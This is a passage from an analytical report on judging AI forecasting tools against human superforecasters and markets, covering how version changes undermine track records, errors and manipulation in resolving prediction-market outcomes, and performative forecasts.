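| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

AI agents held five of the top ten places, but De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. Alexander was less cautious in November, claiming that AI now matches or beats top humans, based partly on The Economist's September coverage of the Cup. Metaculus (2026) opened the autumn Cup on 28 August, and it runs until 1 January 2027.

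A high rank among all entrants can overstate a forecaster's skill. One of Metaculus' own simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half. Most of the people it beat had answered far fewer questions.

De Neufville had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because of how much research an AI can do. He says it can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He also says the agents can't open some web pages, are sometimes overconfident,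 and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment rejects ForecastBench's parity claim. It has a commercial reason to, because it sells human forecasts, but outsiders can check most of its objections against the tests' published designs.

Its main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has stayed fixed since July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged this in its announcement, and also that many of the confidence intervals overlap. It said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that scores may shift as more questions resolve. The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that ForecastBench was still gathering human forecasts. Good Judgment replies that another one-off round would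 only "reset the clock". FutureEval avoids this problem by retesting its Pros each season.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. The objection about working alone is only partly right, because the superforecasters saw one another's reasons after giving their first answers. FutureEval allows more collaboration by letting its Pros discuss each question in the comments.

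Forecasters can't update their predictions over months in either test, but more updating might not favour people, since an AI can easily check the news every hour.

The objection about short-term questions is the hardest to answer. Good Judgment notes that FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so FutureEval shares this weakness with ForecastBench. People write FutureEval's questions, which cover a wide range of subjects, but the questions don't come from decision-makers.

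Some of Good Judgment's own evidence is now out of date. In July it cited Metaculus' statement that the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every contest. That statement fairly described the four seasons up to mid-2025. On 2 September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the much closer spring result. Good Judgment also says that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it admits that this is a small sample.

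Good Judgment recommends combining superforecasters with AI, and the people in these tests may already work this way. Metaculus notes that its Pros use language models too, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo made participants' forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If the Pros relied heavily on such help, FutureEval is comparing AI alone with experts using AI, and the near tie would suggest the experts now add little to the average score. If they used it only to look things up, the near tie is a more impressive result for the bots.

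### Experts, tools and the market

A tool that matches experts may still be no better than the market price. FutureEval's head-to-head scores don't include a market price, so they can't show whether either team would have beaten it. ForecastBench allows that comparison, but both sides saw the crowd's forecasts. Two forecasters who stay close to the same crowd forecast will get similar scores, whatever they know about the question.

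Good Judgment argues that its superforecasters know when to ignore the market. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company chose this example after the event, so it illustrates the skill but doesn't show how often superforecasters are right to ignore the market.

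If the maker of the hypothetical tool describes its score of 0.09 as "superforecaster level", the buyer should ask how many of the same questions the tool and the superforecasters answered, what the confidence interval is for the difference in their scores, and whether the tool was compared with individual superforecasters or with their combined forecast. If the maker answers that the tool beat seven of ten experts on 40 questions, it is probably competent, but the buyer still doesn't know whether it is more accurate than the ten experts' combined forecast or the market price.

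## Deciding whether a record still applies after the tool changes

A forecasting record takes months to build, but a developer can replace the tool behind it in an afternoon. Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament ran from January to mid-April, and the main results appeared on 2 September. The best of Metaculus' own bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Twelve days after the results appeared, Tao, Li and Fan opened a test of AI forecasters that included GPT-5.6 Terra (*ForecastGym*, 2026).

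A tool can also change during the period its record covers. Metaculus let bot makers switch models and rewrite prompts during the season, and kept only its in-house bots fixed. A bot's spring average may therefore combine results from several versions of that bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Cassi AI refined how its system gathers and organises information between January and July 2026.

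Suppose that only 80 of the invented tool's 300 forecasts came from the version now on sale. The standard error of that version's comparison with the market is 0.08/√80, or 0.0089, compared with 0.0046 for all 300 forecasts. The tool's overall deficit of 0.005 is consistent with the earlier versions trailing the market by 0.009 and the current one leading it by 0.006. But that improvement of 0.015 is only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference between versions, so the buyer couldn't tell whether the update helped or the new version was lucky.

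### What happens when one part changes

In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 in-house bots with the same prompt, and most of them differed only in the model. GPT-5.1 came first with an average peer score of 11.3, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 with 8.6. Their 95% intervals overlapped widely (7.2 to 15.5 and 5.1 to 12.1), so GPT-5.2 may well be the better forecaster. OpenAI's o3, the clear winner a year earlier, came fourth.

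Those scores were for versions set to "high" reasoning effort, which lets a model work for longer before it answers. At standard effort, the order reverses, with GPT-5.1 scoring 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scoring 6.5. Metaculus compared eight pairs of high-effort and standard-effort versions, and the high-effort version scored higher in every pair. For GPT-5.1, changing this setting made more difference than replacing the model with its successor, and a maker that advertises "powered by GPT-5.1" doesn't reveal which setting its tool uses.

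Prompts matter less, with some exceptions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 instructions, each added to a plain prompt, on 100 ForecastBench questions with four models from 2024. After a correction for multiple tests, only two instructions had a significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. One of them told the model to use Bayesian reasoning, which might be expected to help.

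A prompt that helps one model can also hurt another. Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* describes a program that tried 100 prompts and kept the best. The winning prompts for GPT-4.1 improved its agreement with the crowd forecast on 230 new questions and did the same for two other OpenAI models, but lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Even with the same model, the gain in testing did not carry over to real outcomes in the live autumn 2025 tournament. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an optimised prompt from this work averaged 2.8 points over about 350 questions, against 4.7 for the original.

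Most search services may be interchangeable, but switching to a poor one makes forecasts noticeably worse. Metaculus gave DeepSeek-R1 eleven different search setups in spring 2026 and couldn't tell which of the leading ones was best, and no service was consistently best over three earlier seasons. Tao and colleagues found larger differences with a more controlled method. While 150 market questions were still open, they saved the results from four search services every two days. After the outcomes were known, they had models forecast from the saved results, so that they could change one part of the setup at a time. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the forecaster, three of the services gave Brier scores between 0.212 and 0.218, and the fourth, Serper, did worse, at 0.255. *AIA Forecaster* reports a similar result on ForecastBench, where its weakest search method did about as well as no search.

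These are some of the larger effects from controlled tests, as increases in the Brier score:

| Change | Source | Questions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to use Bayesian reasoning | Schoenegger and colleagues | 100 | 0.030 |
| Replace GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 5 | Tao and colleagues | 144 | 0.027 |
| Replace Tavily's search with Serper's | Tao and colleagues | 144 | 0.037 |
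| Replace the tool's running notes with a keyword search of old results | Tao and colleagues | 144 | 0.031 |

Each is at least five times the 0.005 by which the invented tool trails the market. Smaller design choices may matter too. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports that a system scored 0.080 when it planned a quantitative model before searching for the inputs, and 0.088 when it searched first, but the test had only 37 events.

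A buyer can't predict a new version's score by adding such effects together, because the parts interact. Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly the weakest of the four models Tao and colleagues tested when it used Tavily's results, but it came close to the others when it used results from another service, Exa.

She also can't judge a tool from a list of its features. After surveying 39 bot makers in autumn 2025, Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. Among the winners in that survey, bots that capped their most extreme forecasts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.48, but in the spring survey the correlation was −0.03. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which reports the spring results, covered 33 features of up to 42 bots and found that no feature was significantly linked to performance after correction for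 the number of tests. Scaffolding may still matter a great deal, but these surveys are too small to show which parts of it matter.

### Changes nobody announces

A tool can change even when its maker does nothing. Model companies commonly let developers request either a dated version of a model or a general name that points to the current version. A tool that uses the general name can switch to a different model when the company updates it. The difference can be large. In late 2024, Metaculus ran bots that were identical except that one used the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other used the October version, which had the same name. The June bot scored −9.9 and the October bot scored 3.6.

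When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches two days later, 71% of the pages the four search services returned for a question were new. Much of this change is news, which a forecaster should want. But unless a tool's maker saved the original pages, it can't repeat last month's live forecast to check whether the tool still works the same way.

Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed the builders of successful tournament bots, who described several hidden failures. Some bots had started from the tournament platform's crowd forecast until the platform cut off access. One builder's code sometimes pasted the wrong text into a prompt. The model still gave an answer, probably a much worse one, and nothing showed that anything had broken. When the same builder changed the prompt that combined several forecasts into one, the model started making its own forecast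 without seeing the research.

A tool's maker can catch silent changes by asking it the same slow-moving questions every week. A builder in the study asked whether humans will go extinct by 2100, because the news rarely changes the answer much. If the tool's answers to fifty such questions all shift in a week without relevant news, the maker should look for a cause.

A record can also go out of date when the tool stays the same. Metaculus' simple GPT-4o bot came 4th in the third quarter of 2024. Two seasons later it came 44th, second to last, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. It probably fell mostly because its rivals used newer models, but a model also becomes less accurate as its training data become outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest in which models' accuracy on true/false questions fell by 21.5% over four years.

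### The version that users get

Even an up-to-date record may describe a version of the tool that customers never use. A maker can afford to spend heavily on each forecast in a tournament. The top 15 prize winners in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, nearly three times as much as the lower half of the winners. One person interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues said his bot cost about three euros per question. At that rate, a subscriber who asks twenty questions a day would cost the maker about 1,800 euros a month, so the maker has a strong reason to give her fewer runs, a smaller model or less reasoning effort.

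The system tested can also differ from the one used. One builder saved money by backtesting a slightly smaller version of his system than the one he entered. Another builder's bot switched off parts of its research as it neared the time limit for a question, so it might do less research when the services it relies on are slow.

Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems built on similar models, though buyers sometimes assume that a chatbot forecasts just as well. If the invented tool scored 0.09 with ten runs per question and the standard subscription includes one, the buyer should ask for the score of the one-run version.

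### Checking a new version

A maker can find out whether its record still applies by treating each update as a small experiment:

1. Record the exact configuration and attach a version number to every forecast. The configuration includes the dated model, the company hosting it, the reasoning setting, the prompts, the search services, any blocked sites, the number of runs, the way the tool combines them, and the limits on time and cost.
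2. Decide in advance which changes are material. Anything that can alter a probability should count until a test shows otherwise, including bug fixes. The maker should also name the largest loss of accuracy it would accept, such as 0.01.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same open questions at the same time, and run each of them more than once.
4. Compare the two sets of forecasts immediately, and compare the scores in pairs as the questions resolve.
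5. Publish each version's score separately.

The repeated runs in step 3 show how much the tool's answers vary from run to run, which depends on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a language model for three forecasts in each of 6,075 cases, and about 96% of the variance was between cases, so the repeated forecasts for each case differed little. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents analyse the same data repeatedly, and two runs reached opposite conclusions 12 to 20% of the time, depending on the model. If the old version's forecasts typically move by three percentage points from one run to the next, a three-point gap between the old and new versions is not evidence that the tool has changed.

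The immediate comparison in step 4 needs no outcomes. Let B be the old version's Brier score, and let g be the typical gap between the two versions' forecasts (the square root of the mean squared gap). On the same questions, the new version's score must lie between

(√B − g)² and (√B + g)²,

however the questions resolve, as long as g is no larger than √B. If B is 0.09 and the typical gap is one percentage point, the new score is between 0.084 and 0.096, and the maker can keep its record without waiting. If the gap is ten points, the new score could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16, and only outcomes can settle the matter.

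When outcomes are needed, the paired test can detect fairly small differences. If the two versions' score differences have a standard deviation of 0.04, then 300 independent questions give a margin of error of 0.0045. The maker has to plan the test while the old version still runs, since model companies eventually withdraw old models.

Saved search results like those of Tao and colleagues can shorten the wait for a new track record, with the usual limits of a backtest, but they can't show how a new search method would have performed.

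### How much the old forecasts are worth

If nobody ran the versions side by side, the buyer can still give the old forecasts some weight. Suppose an update typically changes the tool's true margin over the market by an amount τ, and is as likely to hurt as to help. Then n old forecasts tell her as much about the current version as

n / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

new ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the score differences, 0.08 in this example. For the 220 old forecasts, this gives:

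| Typical effect of an update (τ) | Worth of 220 old forecasts | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | no limit |
| 0.005 | 118 | 256 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 64 |
| 0.02 | 15 | 16 |

The last column is σ²/τ². If updates typically move the margin by 0.01, ten thousand forecasts from the previous version provide as much evidence as 64 from the current one. Combining the 80 current forecasts with an old record equivalent to 50 more puts the hypothetical tool almost exactly level with the market, with a standard error of 0.007.

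### Precedents from investment and medicine

Investment managers face a similar problem when they change employers. The Global Investment Performance Standards, a voluntary code that the CFA Institute maintains, let a new firm link a manager's earlier returns to its own under four conditions. Substantially all the people who made the investment decisions must have joined the new firm. Their decision-making process must remain substantially intact and independent. The firm must have records to support the earlier returns, and there must be no break in the track record. A firm that meets all but the last condition may show the earlier returns but not link them to the later ones.

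The rules on records and breaks apply well to AI tools. A maker that can't produce the old version's dated forecasts shouldn't quote their score, and one that changes its tool materially should show two scores instead of one average. The rule about people has to be adapted, because replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude leaves the maker's staff in place but removes the model that did most of the judging. The investment rules also have to rely on resemblance between the old team and the new one, because nobody can compare them by running both on the same clients' money. A forecasting company can run both versions on the same questions, which gives better evidence than resemblance.

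Medical regulation offers a closer model. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the intended modifications, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

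The invented tool's maker could publish something similar, such as a promise to replace the model at most twice a year and test each replacement beside the old version on 300 questions. It would continue the record only if the 95% interval rules out a loss of more than 0.01, and otherwise start a new one. It should add up the changes from successive updates, because five updates that each cause a loss of 0.004 could all pass the test and together cause a loss of 0.02.

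Two differences weaken the comparison. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan, but a forecasting company would write and assess its own, so it should at least deposit the plan and the test forecasts with a third party. A device maker can also often test an update on old scans with known diagnoses, but a new forecasting model may have been trained on data that includes the answers to old questions.

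### The developer's record across versions

Some makers would reject most of this accounting. They could argue that customers are buying a team's judgment in choosing models, testing prompts and discarding bad ideas, and that a team whose last six versions all forecast well will probably produce a good seventh. The record of the open-source nostreambot gives this view some support. It came 9th in autumn 2025 and 11th in spring 2026, against well over a hundred bots each time. Its author has no control over the models it uses, but has kept it near the top as they changed.

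Metaculus' own bots show how such a record can mislead. The best of them came 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four tournaments, each time with a different model and much the same prompt. Metaculus reports that its best bot then came 10th in the autumn and 18th in the spring, though a buyer in mid-2025 could reasonably have expected the next version to finish near the top. The prompt had done well mainly because most rivals used weaker models or poor scaffolds, and that advantage disappeared as they improved. The early results were also flattering because each is the place of the best of many bots Metaculus entered (42 in the second quarter of 2025).

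Experienced builders don't assume that their updates help. One of the most successful people Dhawka and colleagues interviewed said, "Every time I try and do something fancy, it's worse." In the spring survey, bots that had gone through more live versions did no better than the rest.

A buyer can test the maker's argument by asking for the score of every version it released and the market's score on the same questions. She can then estimate how far each update moved the margin, after allowing for luck, and use the typical movement as τ. If six updates each moved it by about 0.005, the team's consistency is real evidence, and the 220 old forecasts are worth more than a hundred new ones. If each moved it by 0.02, the old forecasts are worth about 15 new ones, even if most of the updates were improvements. Six updates give only a rough estimate of τ, but a maker that can't supply these scores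 hasn't measured the consistency it is asking her to trust.

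## Settling the outcomes: errors, disputes and manipulation

A maker can keep its tool unchanged, register every forecast and still publish a misleading score, because the score also depends on how a resolver rules on what happened. If the tool gives an event a 5% chance and the event doesn't happen, its Brier score is 0.0025. If the resolver wrongly rules that the event did happen, the score is 0.9025. Two such errors among the invented tool's 300 questions would worsen its mean score by 0.006, more than the 0.005 by which it trails the market.

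### Who decides what happened

At the prediction market Kalshi, employees decide each outcome by checking a source named in advance, such as an official statistic, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*).

On Polymarket's international site, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA settle disputed outcomes. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which is $750 according to CoinDesk (2025). If nobody objects within a set period, the proposal stands. A second dispute sends the question to a vote of token holders, which takes two to four days (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Each token carries one vote, and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Polymarket says 0.21% of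 its markets went to a vote over 12 months.

Some questions take little judgment to resolve, because the rules name a data series or an instrument and the resolver only reads off a number. For questions about the news, some AI developers have language models look up the outcomes.

Any of these resolvers can make a mistake. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market*, a $217,000 market on a baseball game in July 2025 was settled in favor of the Dodgers, although the Astros had won 18–1. In other cases the wording leaves two answers open. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, which had two winners although the market's rules allowed only one. People who profit from one answer may also gain control of the ruling, or someone may interfere with the event, or with the report or instrument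 the resolver consults.

### How often automated resolvers are wrong

Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for a resolver that looked up answers with the AI search engine Perplexity. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found a similar rate for FutureSearch's more elaborate system, which uses three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro to research each question and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to break ties. A human expert checked 100 of the system's 1,499 rulings and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, and two were questions the system should have annulled because the required data weren't available. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

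Kota got worse results with three smaller models on 1,189 Kalshi questions. Their best combined vote agreed with Kalshi's rulings 83.43% of the time, only one point better than the best single model, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated, agreement fell to about 76%, because some dropped correct answers for wrong ones that other models stated confidently. Newer models would probably do better, and some of the disagreements may have been Kalshi's errors.

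At an error rate of 1 to 5%, the invented tool's record would contain 3 to 15 wrong outcomes. At Polymarket's rate of 0.21%, 300 markets would produce fewer than one disputed vote. A buyer should worry more about careless automated resolution than about publicized scandals, unless the questions are unusually contentious.

Suppose the tool always gives a probability of 10% or 90% and would score 0.09 if every outcome were recorded correctly. The expected score rises to 0.096 if the resolver reverses 1% of outcomes at random, and to 0.122 if it reverses 5%.

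A wrong ruling has less effect on a comparison with the market, because it usually worsens both scores. When a resolver wrongly rules "yes" instead of "no", the tool loses 2(m − p) relative to the market, where p is the tool's forecast and m is the market price. If the tool said 5% and the market said 8%, one wrong "yes" changes the average gap between their scores over 300 questions by only 0.0002.

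### Why wrong rulings reward caution

If a resolver reverses a share η of outcomes at random, an event with true probability p gets a "yes" ruling with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p.

If η is 5%, an impossible event is still recorded as a "yes" 5% of the time, so a forecaster who correctly gives such events a 0% chance will eventually get a log score of minus infinity.

Paleka and colleagues prove that caution pays even when few questions are close to certain. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If she reports them honestly, her expected log loss is ½ + η. Suppose she instead raises every forecast below some limit t to t, and lowers every forecast above 1 − t to 1 − t. Her expected loss becomes

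½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t),

which is smallest when t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

For a 5% error rate, the lower limit t is 9.1%, so the forecaster does best if she never goes below 9.1% or above 90.9%. The lower limit is higher than 5% because it replaces all her forecasts between 0 and 9.1%, and those questions have an average 9.1% chance of a "yes" ruling.

Her expected loss falls only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545, and with a 1% error rate it falls by just 0.0002. The same limit is best under the Brier score, but at a 5% error rate it improves that score by only about 0.0003.

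A single error can matter more. If the invented tool gives an event 0.1% and the resolver wrongly rules "yes", its mean score over 300 questions worsens by 0.023 under the log score and by 0.003 under the Brier score. An evaluator who chooses the log score because she cares about rare disasters therefore has to check the outcomes of questions about them especially carefully.

Real errors are probably less even than the proof assumes. A resolver that searches the news might miss obscure events and wrongly rule "no" more often than "yes". In that case, only high forecasts would need much caution.

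### The suit and the minerals deal

In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set. An initial "yes" was disputed, and "no" then won 93.25% of the token holders' vote, according to PolymarketGuide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market's trading volume reached $242 million.

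Losing traders alleged that large token holders had manipulated the vote. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied this, and nobody has established that it happened. The ruling was at least consistent with an earlier one. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

The ruling on a minerals deal is harder to defend. Traders in this $7 million market bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. CoinDesk reports that the "yes" price rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, and that the market resolved "yes" without any official agreement. Many users suspected a large UMA holder of forcing the result. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a trader who blamed negligence instead. He argued that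 the usual large voters had ignored a clarification to collect their rewards and avoid penalties. Polymarket refused refunds. The lack of an agreement is well documented, but a deliberate attack remains an allegation. A forecaster who had given the deal 5% would have scored 0.9025 whether the ruling came from manipulation or negligence.

Better wording might have prevented the dispute over the suit market, but it may not prevent most others. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. The models may also have scored low because they were poor at spotting ambiguous rules.

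### Voters with money on the answer

Devor examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA holders had decided. In 36, at least one voter had a bet on the question, and all of these voters voted for the answer that would pay them. This doesn't prove they voted dishonestly, because someone who believes the answer is "no" might bet on it and vote for it. Lambur said these votes had not changed any result.

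A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised by Chepkova (2026) in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found such a stake in only about one in five disputes. The two newspapers may have linked voters to betting accounts differently. The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. One prominent voter admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on, and said the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The conflicts of interest are well established, but it is unclear how often they decide a ruling.

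### Tampering with maps, sensors and news reports

Gamblers who can't control how a market is settled may still be able to change the evidence used to settle it. In November 2025, a $1.3 million Polymarket market depended on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. To settle it, Polymarket relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a false Russian advance appeared on the map on 15 November, as the market was resolving.

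The institute confirmed in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", which it removed before work began the next day. The statement didn't mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website, and that an unnamed source indicated it had fired him. The institute did not confirm the firing, so the motive for the false edit is not established.

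A brief edit may have been enough. Under the rules of a similar market on the town, which Struct reproduces, Russia's first capture of a certain intersection counts even if Russia later loses control of it. This is sensible for real battles, but it means that a falsely reported capture would still count after the report was corrected.

In April 2026, gamblers won money on two sudden temperature spikes at a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. Euronews (2026) reports that the reading rose 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April. On 15 April, one trader made $21,398 profit on a $119 bet, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). No other station in the area recorded the 15 April spike. France's weather service told DL News that it had filed a complaint about tampering, based on sensor data and "physical findings regarding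 one of our instruments". This is strong evidence of interference. However, the popular story about a hairdryer was speculation, and the authorities had not publicly identified a culprit by late April.

Such tampering could also affect ForecastBench, a benchmark that involves no betting. According to Paleka and colleagues, one of its question templates is about temperatures at French weather stations.

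Gamblers have also put pressure on a journalist. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Gamblers bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the market's rules excluded intercepted missiles. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) describes requests to change his report, a forged email in which he seemed to agree, and threats against his life. Someone also offered a colleague a share of the winnings for persuading him, but Fabian didn't change the report. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the threatening messages, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

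### Forecasting the ruling instead of the fact

A proper score rewards a tool for predicting the official ruling on a question, which may differ from what happened. In March 2026, a $12 million Polymarket market asked whether Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had spoken about the Iran war, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. Devor reports that the price of "yes" climbed to 96.5% on 29 March without fresh news, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the votes had announced a "yes" vote in an online chat. Polymarket then published a clarification, dozens of voters changed their votes, and the market resolved "no".

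Suppose a tool had put the chance that the two men had really spoken at 80%. It also expected a "yes" ruling 60% of the time if they had and 5% of the time if they hadn't. The probability of a "yes" ruling was then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 49%.

Reporting 80% would worsen its expected Brier score by (0.80 − 0.49)², or about 0.1. A developer who tunes a tool on many such questions will therefore teach it to read rules, precedents and voters' chat messages. Traders already take these into account. PolymarketGuide notes that "yes" never rose above 20 cents in the suit market's final days, even though many articles called the outfit a suit, and attributes this to the earlier ruling.

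A trader needs the probability of a market's ruling, because the ruling decides who gets paid. Similarly, a company whose contract depends on an official inflation figure needs a forecast of that figure, even if the figure is wrong. But a company deciding whether to evacuate its staff needs the probability that missiles will land, however a market defines a strike. A tool can forecast both the ruling and the event, but usually only its forecast of the ruling is scored. If the two probabilities often differ by a lot, the tool's record is weaker evidence about its forecasts of the event.

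The date of a ruling can also be misleading. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that meets the market's rules, because the delay before the ruling depends on the resolution process. An evaluator should count only forecasts made before that date. Otherwise a tool can earn points by reading the outcome in the news while voters are still debating the ruling.

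### Defences and their costs

Naming one source in advance prevents many arguments, but it also lets a cheat know what to tamper with. After the Paris spikes, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, which still leaves one instrument to protect. Requiring two nearby stations to agree would be safer, though some questions would go unsettled because the readings differed without any tampering. Brief tampering also has less effect on a continuous 24-hour average than on the day's highest temperature. A half-hour spike of 4°C can decide a question about the high, but it moves the average by less than 0.1°C.

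Waiting for final data before settling a question also helps. The false map edit was gone by the next morning, and the institute now marks when each day's map is final. A question that counted only final maps would have avoided that error, though forecasters would have waited longer for their scores.

A second, independent resolver can catch honest mistakes. Bosse and colleagues found that a careful manual check took 13 minutes on average, so checking all 300 questions would take 65 hours. Kota suggests accepting the AI's answer when all models agree with high confidence. They did so on 47% of his questions, and those answers were 97.87% accurate. For the invented tool, this would cut the manual work to about 34 hours and leave about three wrong rulings among the unchecked questions. The resolver should use a different model from the tool's, since a model that misread a report when forecasting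 may misread it again when grading.

The maker shouldn't recheck only the questions on which its tool did badly. With a 5% error rate, if the tool is on the right side nine times in ten, about 13 or 14 of the 15 wrong rulings would make it look worse, and one or two would make it look better. If the maker corrected only the rulings that made the tool look worse, the others would still make its score about 0.004 better than it should be. Whoever rechecks the rulings shouldn't see the forecasts.

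Annulling a question is appropriate when its source stops publishing or the question makes no sense. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%, which would be 24 of the invented tool's questions. A maker that could choose which questions to annul after seeing the outcomes could delete its worst misses, so the grounds for annulment have to be public before the forecasts are made. But strict grounds tend to remove messy events such as wars, which may be what the buyer cares about.

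An appeal panel can correct a bad ruling, provided its members have no stake in the answer. Kalshi's committee is easier to hold responsible than UMA's voters, who are anonymous, but relying on it means trusting one company. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a 2025 reform that lets only approved people propose outcomes. This should reduce careless proposals, but it doesn't change who votes. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Polymarket banned bets by anyone able to influence an event's outcome. Anonymous accounts make such a rule hard to enforce. Polymarket once refunded traders after a vote it considered wrong, but a refund doesn't correct anyone's forecasting score.

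A maker can also report its score with and without disputed questions, and rescore its rivals on the same questions. Suppose the invented tool gave 5% to two events that received disputed "yes" rulings. Without them, its score improves from 0.090 to 0.085. If the market price was also 5% for both events, the market's score improves by about as much and the gap stays at 0.005. If traders had foreseen the rulings and the price was 90%, the market's score hardly changes, and the two scores are about equal. The maker should count a question as disputed only if somebody filed a formal objection, so that it can't exclude its bad misses by calling them disputed.

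Finally, an evaluator can choose questions with little money at stake, so that nobody has much reason to bribe a voter or heat a sensor. The drawback is that fewer people will follow these questions and notice an honest mistake. She also has to check other sites, because a question with no prize on her own benchmark may depend on the same map or thermometer as a million-dollar bet elsewhere.

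## Scoring forecasts that influence the events they predict

Even when every outcome is judged correctly, a score can mislead because some forecasts change what happens. If a well-known forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and bring it down. Such a forecast is performative, meaning that publishing it changes the probability of the event. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty doesn't cover performative forecasts, because it assumes the event has the same probability whatever the forecaster reports.

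An honest forecaster whose forecast can influence the event should look for a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the event's probability after people have read it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the idea to 1954, when the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction can exist. If the event's probability varies continuously with the forecast, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. The probability can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range.

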